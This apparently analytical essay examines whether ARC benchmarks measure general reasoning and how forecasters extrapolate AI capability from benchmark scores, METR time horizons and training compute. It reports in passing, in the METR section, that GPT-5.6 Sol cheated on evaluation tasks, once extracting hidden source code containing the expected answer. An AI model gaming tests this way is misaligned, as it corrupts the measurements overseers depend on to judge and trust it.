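Suppose a music school introduces an entrance test to find pupils who will learn their instruments quickly. Pupils with high scores should go on to do so, and the scores should predict progress better than the ordinary exam marks the school already has. If exam marks predict progress just as well, the test probably measures something general, such as diligence, and the school could drop it.

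ARC scores have to meet both requirements. To check whether they add information, a forecaster could find two models that score equally on other benchmarks but differently on ARC, then see which does better on another kind of problem that neither developer has prepared for. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) runs a similar test on many benchmarks, hiding the scores on one and predicting them from the rest, using either a single overall index or several separate abilities. If the separate abilities predict better, the single index leaves out real information.

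Zhu tried this on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. Separate abilities predicted the hidden scores slightly better than a single index with simple linear methods, but the single index did better with methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, separate abilities had a similar advantage on the eight other benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. So a single index misses some of the information in the scores, but this isn't specific to the work benchmarks. None of the twelve benchmarks tests unfamiliar puzzles, so ARC's own contribution remains unmeasured.

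### One factor behind most scores

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. With one factor, the model is

$$z_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is how far model *i* scores above or below the average on benchmark *j*, in standard deviations. The factor *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, the loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the ε terms for different benchmarks are uncorrelated, scores on two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variation in scores on the first benchmark and 0.8² = 64% on the second.

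Kearns describes an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to 96 model configurations with complete scores, and the leading component accounted for 79.4%. The last two results aren't independent, because both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In batteries of mental tests that people take, the leading component typically accounts for 40–60%.

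These shares mostly restate how well the benchmarks agree on average. If every pair among *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the leading component holds

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

of the variance. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, which gives 81%, close to the actual figure.

A shared factor in benchmark scores does not necessarily reflect a shared ability. A company might have one team working on chess and another on translation. If the chess scores over four years are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the translation scores are 10, 30, 50 and 70, the two are perfectly correlated even if neither team's work helped the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this a "contingent" world, in which developers must work on each improvement separately. In a "deep" world, seemingly unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so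 improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but ARC results are far more useful for forecasting in a deep one.

Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variance in the leading factor (an R² of 0.505). To see what that could do to an ordinary correlation, take two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 and suppose that each follows the date as closely as the leading factor does. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of the date is

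$$\frac{0.79-0.505}{1-0.505}\approx 0.58.$$

Models released at the same time would still tend to be strong or weak on both benchmarks, though less consistently. Later models had better training, so removing the effect of release date also removes some real progress. The 0.58 is therefore not simply the true agreement between the benchmarks. Kearns found a smaller drop, from 0.64 to 0.48, after removing the effect of model size from an older set of scores.

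Some evidence favours the contingent view. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Relative to their general ability, the Claude models did better at operating computers and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number, and these numbers fitted the scores on most well-covered benchmarks fairly well. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on one that involves images. Developers' priorities evidently affect scores, though less than general progress does.

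### Where ARC falls

Epoch AI calculates a general index for 264 models from 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Epoch chose to include the two ARC benchmarks, so their inclusion isn't evidence that they measure the same thing as the others. A forecaster who compares an ARC score with the index is also comparing it with a number partly calculated from ARC scores.

Epoch AI's Claudiness analysis covered only benchmarks created since 2023, which excludes ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is not among the dozen benchmarks that carry 80% of the leading component's weight. This could be a sign that ARC is unusual, though ARC-AGI-2 might be among the benchmarks with smaller weights.

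Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation is 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. If ARC's correlation with other benchmarks were around 0.7, it would be typical, and its scores would add little to what a forecaster could learn from an average of the others. A much lower correlation would mean that ARC measured something different, but that might not be reasoning, since trouble with the answer format would also lower the correlation.

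Epoch AI has suggested using an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark to distinguish the deep view from the contingent one. If scores on even that benchmark correlated with general ability, that would support the deep view. ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate, but there was little time to use it. In March 2026 the best models all scored under 1%, too close together for their scores to correlate reliably with anything. By December the best scores with developers' own memory features were close to 100%, which again left almost no difference to compare. Only the minimal Standard harness still separated the leading models, and scores on it also depend on how well the models take notes.

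Even if ARC scores correlated highly with scores on other new problems among AI models, that wouldn't put models and people on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so benchmarks can't all be ordered by difficulty on a single line. ARC-AGI-1 was a clear example in 2024, when crowd-workers easily outscored GPT-4o on it. The paper fits four axes of skill instead of one to account for such benchmarks.

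### Did the shared factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divides models by period and measures the leading component separately in each, using four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. (Krakauer's wider collection includes a test called ARC, but it appears to be an older set of science questions, not Chollet's puzzles.)

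| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the leading component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that general ability split when reasoning models appeared, with some models excelling at searching for solutions and others at broad recall. Such a split would fit the distinction ARC's designers have always made between reasoning and stored knowledge. It would also mean that knowledge exams had become a worse guide to reasoning.

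These numbers are too weak to show that abilities have split. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the leading component would hold at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The best models had also nearly reached the maximum score on some of these benchmarks by then. When every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences come mostly from chance and errors in the questions, so the correlation falls even if abilities haven't split. In July 2026, with newer and harder tests, Zhu's leading component still held 79.4% of the variance. Zhu's sample includes models of different ages and several settings of the same model, which raises agreement between tests. The result therefore doesn't refute Krakauer, but it makes a lasting split less likely.

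### Why Sol could prove a theorem and lose the games

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is about networks of points joined by links. The conjecture was that if no single link is the only connection between two parts of a network, one can always choose a collection of loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. In a tetrahedron, for example, each edge borders two of the four triangular faces, so the four triangles are the required loops. If a network can be drawn on a flat surface without links crossing, the boundaries of the regions in the drawing serve as the loops. The difficult cases are networks that cannot be drawn this way.

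OpenAI says that Sol solved this problem. Part of the contrast with Sol's low score on the games comes from how people count successes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems. It has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of solving at least one, and its developer will announce that one. On a benchmark of the same 100 problems, the model would score about 1%. ARC-AGI-3 also averages over every game, so a low score conflicts less with a famous proof than it seems to.

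Another possible explanation for Sol's low score is the ARC-AGI-3 setup, which deleted the model's reasoning. If that caused the low score, Sol should do much better with its memory intact, and it should also cope with unfamiliar games in other software. Its score on the public games nearly tripled when it kept its reasoning, and it reached 95% with the harness that Zeng and colleagues built. OpenAI adds that Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game is a sequel and prints its rules on the cards. Chollet accepts general-purpose memory settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

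Sol may instead have been poor at exploring. A conjecture comes with a precise goal and all the necessary definitions, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. If exploration was the problem, restoring Sol's memory shouldn't be enough, but Sol should do well once directed to form and test theories. The results fit both predictions. With its memory restored, Sol still scored below the average human tester, and it reached 95% with a harness that made it write down and test the game's rules. Nobody had told it those rules, so it could evidently explore, but it didn't do so reliably without direction.

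The two tasks may also be new in different ways. The proof of the conjecture was new, but it used existing vocabulary, and mathematicians had published partial results for decades. A game in ARC-AGI-3 has rules a child could learn, but there is no literature on it. If this difference is what matters, success at one task should be a poor guide to success at the other, and people might show the opposite pattern from Sol. Ordinary members of the public did finish many of the games, and very few of them could prove a theorem in graph theory.

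Of the three explanations, the setup has the best experimental support, because OpenAI changed it without changing the model. It can't be the whole explanation, and the other two are hard to separate. One test would be to give Sol the complete rules of each game in the minimal harness. If its only problem was exploration, it should then win most of the games, but if it struggles with anything that lacks a familiar vocabulary, it should still do badly. A forecaster in July who relied on the 7.8% alone would have had no reason to expect the mathematics that followed, and one who relied on the proof alone would have expected a far higher score on the games.

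### Three open problems

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled much better-known questions. One concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, which can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist. Trying all the possibilities takes 2^*n* steps, and the best general methods known took about 1.31^*n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method would need at least *c*^*n* steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above 1.

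The refutation is a method that takes

$$2^{o(n)}$$

steps, where *o*(*n*) stands for something that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. If the exponent were *n*/log₂*n*, for example, a problem with 1,024 variables would take about 2¹⁰² steps, against about 2³⁹⁹ for the older methods. Both are far out of reach of any computer, so the discovery matters for theory more than for practice. It removes the basis for many published arguments that other problems are hard.

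Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a proof that a computer had checked line by line. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The method itself was new. Specialists had failed to find one for about 25 years, and many assumed that none existed. The quick simplifications suggest that experts could understand the central idea with concepts they already had.

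*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the problem on 2 December. Rotating ordinary space about an axis leaves the axis in place, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, similarly maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The Claude model built a transformation that doesn't. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such transformations on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space in the 1970s and 1980s, so mathematicians already knew what sort of object to look for, but not whether one could exist on a Hilbert space.

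The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Faisal credits the proof to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. This joint proof is harder to interpret than the 3-SAT result, because Alpöge may have made the choices that required the most insight.

### Recombining known ideas or creating new ones

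These problems had no published answers, so recalling an answer can't explain the results. Blind search can't explain them either. If a proof needs 30 decisions with ten plausible options each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. A system that finds the proof in days must be good at judging which approaches are promising. Solving these problems is better evidence of reasoning about new problems than any ARC score, because no developer could have generated a million solved problems that closely resembled the Riemann hypothesis.

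An open problem is never an exact repeat of the training data, but it may still be of a familiar kind. A developer could have trained a model on a vast number of smaller proofs, which would cover most of the individual steps. The models' training data also included the problem statements, the history of failed attempts and the standard techniques. Computer checking doesn't settle whether a problem was familiar, because it tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether its ideas are original. The small-model experiments don't settle it either. In those, reinforcement learning taught models to combine known operations in new ways, and a long proof might need nothing more than that.

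According to Faisal, ARC Prize concluded in December that frontier AI could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalised them, using the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, including finding goals. The claim about shared abilities is hard to reconcile with Sol, which succeeded at the mathematics first and at the games only with help. It also seems inconsistent with the mathematical problems, because people had already set the goal. But the claim about formalisation fits all three proofs, since mathematicians had stated each problem precisely and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution.

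### Where feedback is slow or goals are vague

Outside mathematics, questions are often imprecise and their answers slow to check. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions about whether each would happen, by what mechanism and when. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time, but was right on only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would occur. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

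One question was whether researchers would find a kind of opioid compound that strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no, and when asked for a date, it guessed November 2029. The result had appeared in December 2025. When the model had to propose its own approaches, they were usually feasible but averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the methods that had worked.

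On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored about 50.3% for advances that became public before its training data ended, hardly better than for later ones. The questions were therefore probably too narrow, or the altered versions too similar to the real ones, to measure foresight, so the result may not reflect a failure to judge new research. Whether an advance appears by a given month also depends on funding and luck. The weak match between proposed and successful methods is more informative, though a different method might have worked as well. Newer models may also do better.

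Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes TasteVal, in which a model receives a fixed research problem about building AI systems, designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline from 24 experts by a factor of 2.3 on a measure of computing efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. TasteVal measures how well a model investigates a problem it is given, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick problems worth investigating.

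Clark also reports on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, though it had nearly reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. About a fifth of the failures came from missing a decisive detail and another fifth from misidentifying something in the scene, which means much of the shortfall is in seeing rather than reasoning. The ARC score would still have badly misled a forecaster planning to use a model in a warehouse. ARC Prize itself warned in September that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

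### The invention gap

ARC Prize calls what remains an "invention gap", and Faisal reports that its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will target tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In August, before the autumn's proofs, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, 2026) presented a similar view from Google DeepMind's Tom Zahavy, that current models can't make the intellectual leap to a new idea. The proofs don't refute this, because solving a problem that others have posed is different from conceiving a new theory. But they have extended what AI is known to be able to do. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote early in 2026 that AI had not yet shown transformative creativity, and by October saw "a tremendous advancement" in creative-seeming mathematics.

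It is hard to say where recombination ends and invention begins. Much of what people call invention also combines existing ideas, and a sceptic can describe almost any proof as a combination of known steps once it is written down. A more useful criterion is whether other researchers use a new concept to solve different problems. If the idea behind the 3-SAT method proves widely useful, it will look like an invention, though no test could have classified it as one in October.

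This makes the gap hard to measure with a benchmark. To score answers automatically, the designers need a known solution or a reliable way to check new ones. If they have a solution, somebody has already had the idea, and a model may reach it through similar ideas in its training data. If they have only a checker, the task resembles the formalised open problems that AI systems have begun to solve. Human judges could assess originality directly, but they would disagree, and it can take years to learn which new ideas were good.

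## Forecasting scores by fitting curves

Even a perfect test of reasoning would help forecasters only if they could predict future scores on it. The simplest method is to draw a curve through past scores and extend it. In July 2026, the date this method predicted for the best ARC-AGI-3 score to reach 50% varied by a year and a half depending on the type of curve. Other methods pool results from many benchmarks, or base the forecast on the length of the tasks models can complete or the computation used to train the models.

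### Why a bounded score calls for an S-shaped curve

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. While a test is far too hard, a better model gains very little, because it still fails nearly every task. The gains are largest when many tasks are close to the limit of what models can do, and they shrink again when only the hardest tasks remain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic,

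$$S(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint (the date when the score is half the ceiling), and *k* sets how steep the rise is.

Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula becomes

$$S(t)\approx L\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}.$$

This is an exponential. Early scores determine *k* and the product *Le*^(−*kt*₀), but not the ceiling *L* and the midpoint *t*₀ separately. If you double the ceiling and move the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*k*, the early part of the curve hardly changes.

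A forecaster knows that the ceiling on a benchmark score is at most 100%, though it may be slightly lower if some answer keys are wrong. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases from three companies at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that they all fail on the same few questions.

### ARC-AGI-3 from two scores

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). On 9 July, 106 days later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. A forecaster could have extrapolated from these two points in at least three ways.

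A straight line rises by 0.069 percentage points a day, so it reaches 50% after another 615 days. An exponential multiplies the score by 15.6 in 106 days, so it doubles every 27 days. A logistic with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line when each score *s* is converted into its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The log-odds rose from −5.29 to −2.47, or by 0.0266 a day. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the logistic reaches it after another 93 days.

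| Curve through the two scores | Score on 3 September | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12% | March 2028 |
| Exponential | 33% | 19 September 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 27% | 10 October 2026 |

On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. All three forecasts were too low, and the straight line was far too low. The logistic curve did not reach 62.7% until 29 October, so the rise took half the forecast time.

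A logistic curve with a ceiling of only 10% would also have passed exactly through both scores. Its midpoint is in early June, and it gives 9.7% for 3 September. A forecaster who rejected this curve needed a reason beyond the two scores to think that progress would continue.

### Adding the scores in between

Two more models broke the record before September. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% at the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, so the model's maximum score may have been higher.

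| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds | Daily rise in log-odds since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 | 0.016 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.47 | 0.045 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 0.109 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.52 | 0.033 |

The rates in the last column would all be equal if the scores had followed a logistic curve, but the fastest is nearly seven times the slowest. The forecast depends heavily on which scores the forecaster uses. A logistic curve through the March and June scores reaches 50% in mid-February 2027. The curve through the June score and Sol's reaches 50% on 2 September 2026, and the curve through the two July scores does so on about 1 August.

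An exponential can forecast scores better than a logistic curve for a few weeks, even though it must eventually exceed 100%. The best logistic fit to the log-odds of all four scores up to July gives 45% for 3 September. An exponential fitted to the same scores gives 59%, which is closer to the true score. But the exponential passes 100% around 20 September and reaches about 490% by 9 November, the date ARC Prize lists for Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, and the logistic fit predicted 88%.

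Scores also shift when the scoring rules or test setup change, and no formula corrects for this. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline used for scoring, with an estimated effect of about half a percentage point. If the new rules would have raised the March score to 1%, the two-point logistic would reach 50% on 9 November instead of 10 October. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's public score without a new model, by changing two memory settings. The foundation's list of results has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness labels. It gives 30.16% for Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but the second figure comes from the Provider Adapter, so a curve fitted to that column partly reflects the change of harness.

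### Why one good forecast proves little

The forecaster who used only the June score and Sol's would have predicted 2 September, within a day of Astra's result. But there was no reason in July to prefer that pair of scores to the others, which gave dates from August 2026 to February 2027. When there are enough reasonable methods to choose from, one is likely to come close by luck. If a worthless method has a one-in-four chance of landing within a month of the true date, five independent methods of this kind have a 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

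The date also depended partly on a company's decision. Records change only when somebody releases and tests a new model, so they move in steps. If OpenAI had released the same model, Astra, in November, the forecast of 10 October would have looked too early.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend heavily on the harness used to test the models. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge extrapolated from scores of 0.43%, 1.5% and 7.8% and expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Models did so within eight weeks with the Provider Adapter, but the best score with the Standard harness was still 81.2% in early December.

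### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

A curve fitted to one benchmark ignores everything that other tests show about how fast models are improving. Ho and colleagues use the same S-shape but replace the date with an estimate of ability:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

*C*ₘ is the ability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark change with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The team estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the scores, so they set the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data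 and a different scale.

Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 4. GPT-5, with an estimated ability of 2.65, would score σ(4 × −0.55) = 10%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the top score would be 50% a year later and 90% a year after that. When ability rises steadily, the method predicts that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve over time, with a speed estimated from all the benchmarks together.

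The method still requires the new benchmark's difficulty and slope, and when every model scores near zero, the scores give almost no information about either. For example, a model with an ability of 2.6 would score 0.37% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 4, but also on one with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 14. Weaker models would score close to zero on both. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the best models would reach 50% after about two and a half years on the first benchmark and nine months on the second. ARC-AGI-3 had this problem at its launch, when the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

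Ho and colleagues noticed the problem in their own results. Most scores on the newest benchmarks lay on what they call the "flat part of the sigmoid", and they think this made them overestimate how hard those tests were. Overestimating a test's difficulty makes the forecast date later.

Their main forecast is an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, almost two years from now. That gain would be three times as large as the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also tested the method on data up to September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that has set a new record since then was a reasoning model, a type that was rare in the earlier data.

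A sudden speed-up should be easier to see in a combined index than in one benchmark. The team found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. But their procedure also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so a forecaster should treat such a result as a reason to look for other evidence.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, about five times the previous record. Yet The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 161.61 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just above GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.01. A single ability number can explain both results only if ARC-AGI-3 scores rise extremely sharply with ability. More likely, the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on something the other benchmarks barely measured, such as how well a model keeps notes.

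### METR's measure of task length

The research organisation METR avoids the ceiling of 100% by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits

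$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours, β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the model has a 73% chance on a one-hour task and a 27% chance on a four-hour one. The formula resembles that of Ho and colleagues, but the difficulty of each task comes from human working time instead of from the models' scores.

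METR measures the horizon on self-contained tasks that a program can score. Models do worse on messier work, so a two-hour horizon doesn't cover every kind of two-hour job. It also doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised.

The best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. Both figures cover the same period, so the difference comes from the change in tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

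### Exponential or S-shaped?

METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown. It rejects a logistic curve because, as the algebra above shows, the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Time horizons also lack the known maximum that could help estimate the ceiling for a test score.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

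That comparison unfairly favors the S-curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominate. Missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating a one-minute horizon fivefold adds 16. Their curve also has an extra parameter. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

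Their second model treats the horizon as a product of two technologies:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big).$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* the quality of the base model and *r* the quality of its trained reasoning. Both *b* and *r* follow their own S-curves over time. If *r* starts to rise quickly as *b* levels off, their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint of the base-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this view, continued exponential growth requires a third technology to arrive in time. This is a useful way to state the disagreement, although the history of AI gives some reason to expect a third technology.

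Later measurements are evidence against the simple S-curve. GPT-5 was released two months after the curve's midpoint and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so this one must level off below about five hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours by its standard method, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. For the same date, doubling GPT-5's horizon every 131 days gives about 13 hours, and Ho and colleagues' trend, converted with their own formula, gives about 18.

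The estimate for Sol is a weak basis for any of these conclusions, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. At one doubling every 131 days, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 20 months of progress.

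The two-part model and METR's exponential stay close together until about July 2026 and then separate, but the measurements needed to choose between them are missing. As of August, METR's page listed no new horizon after 8 May, and METR warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Both curves predict horizons near or above 16 hours, so METR needs longer tasks to tell them apart.

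A related measure from September does not suggest a slowdown. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers questions that a model answers without writing out any reasoning. Its authors had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimated Astra's at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on their questions, but the horizon clearly grew faster than they had forecast. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so this result can't be used to choose between the two curves for METR's measure.

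### Forecasts from training compute

Fitting a curve to scores over time doesn't explain why they rise. Forecasts based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, start from a cause that companies can plan and investors can see. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware costs and investment. They add that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to check such forecasting models against.

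Ho and colleagues relate ability to training compute *F* by

$$C=k\ln F+b,$$

where *b* represents the quality of the training methods. Their average for *k* is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year, as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have. If compute stopped growing, the gain of 1.65 units that they expect by October 2028 would therefore take five and a half years instead of three. But their range for progress from methods alone runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which stretches the answer from about 3 years to 16. The uncertainty comes largely from *k*, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models.

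Forecasters can also use compute to predict when a trend will change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget, a developer can multiply that spending by ten and raise the total by only 9%. If it takes half, the same step makes the total five and a half times as large. The budget arithmetic is sound, but the forecast assumes that developers won't find a cheaper way to get the same gains.

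ARC-AGI-3 scores can depend heavily on reasoning effort, which training compute doesn't measure. With the same harness and the same training, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. A forecast based on training compute alone would predict the same score for both runs.

### An audit of the public record

Testing whether ability follows compute requires measures of both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems using evidence up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

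The gaps differ between open and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including all those from 2026. A forecaster who fits a line to the seven systems with both figures is therefore studying older closed models and must assume that newer ones behave the same way. Costa chose the systems for this purpose and does not claim that they represent all releases, but they include many of the models that forecasters care about most.

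Changing a benchmark's tasks can also distort the measured trend. Seven systems had horizons on both METR's old and new tasks. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported. Joining the two series without a correction would therefore show an acceleration that came mostly from the new tasks.

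The correction is uncertain. With so few shared systems, Costa could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems. The choice of scale also matters. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.98 in plain logarithms. MMLU-Pro therefore looks like MMLU with a constant added when scores are in log-odds, but like a different test when they are in plain logarithms.

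ARC has no such link between its versions. On 9 July, GPT-5.6's scores were 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody could have derived the second score from the first.

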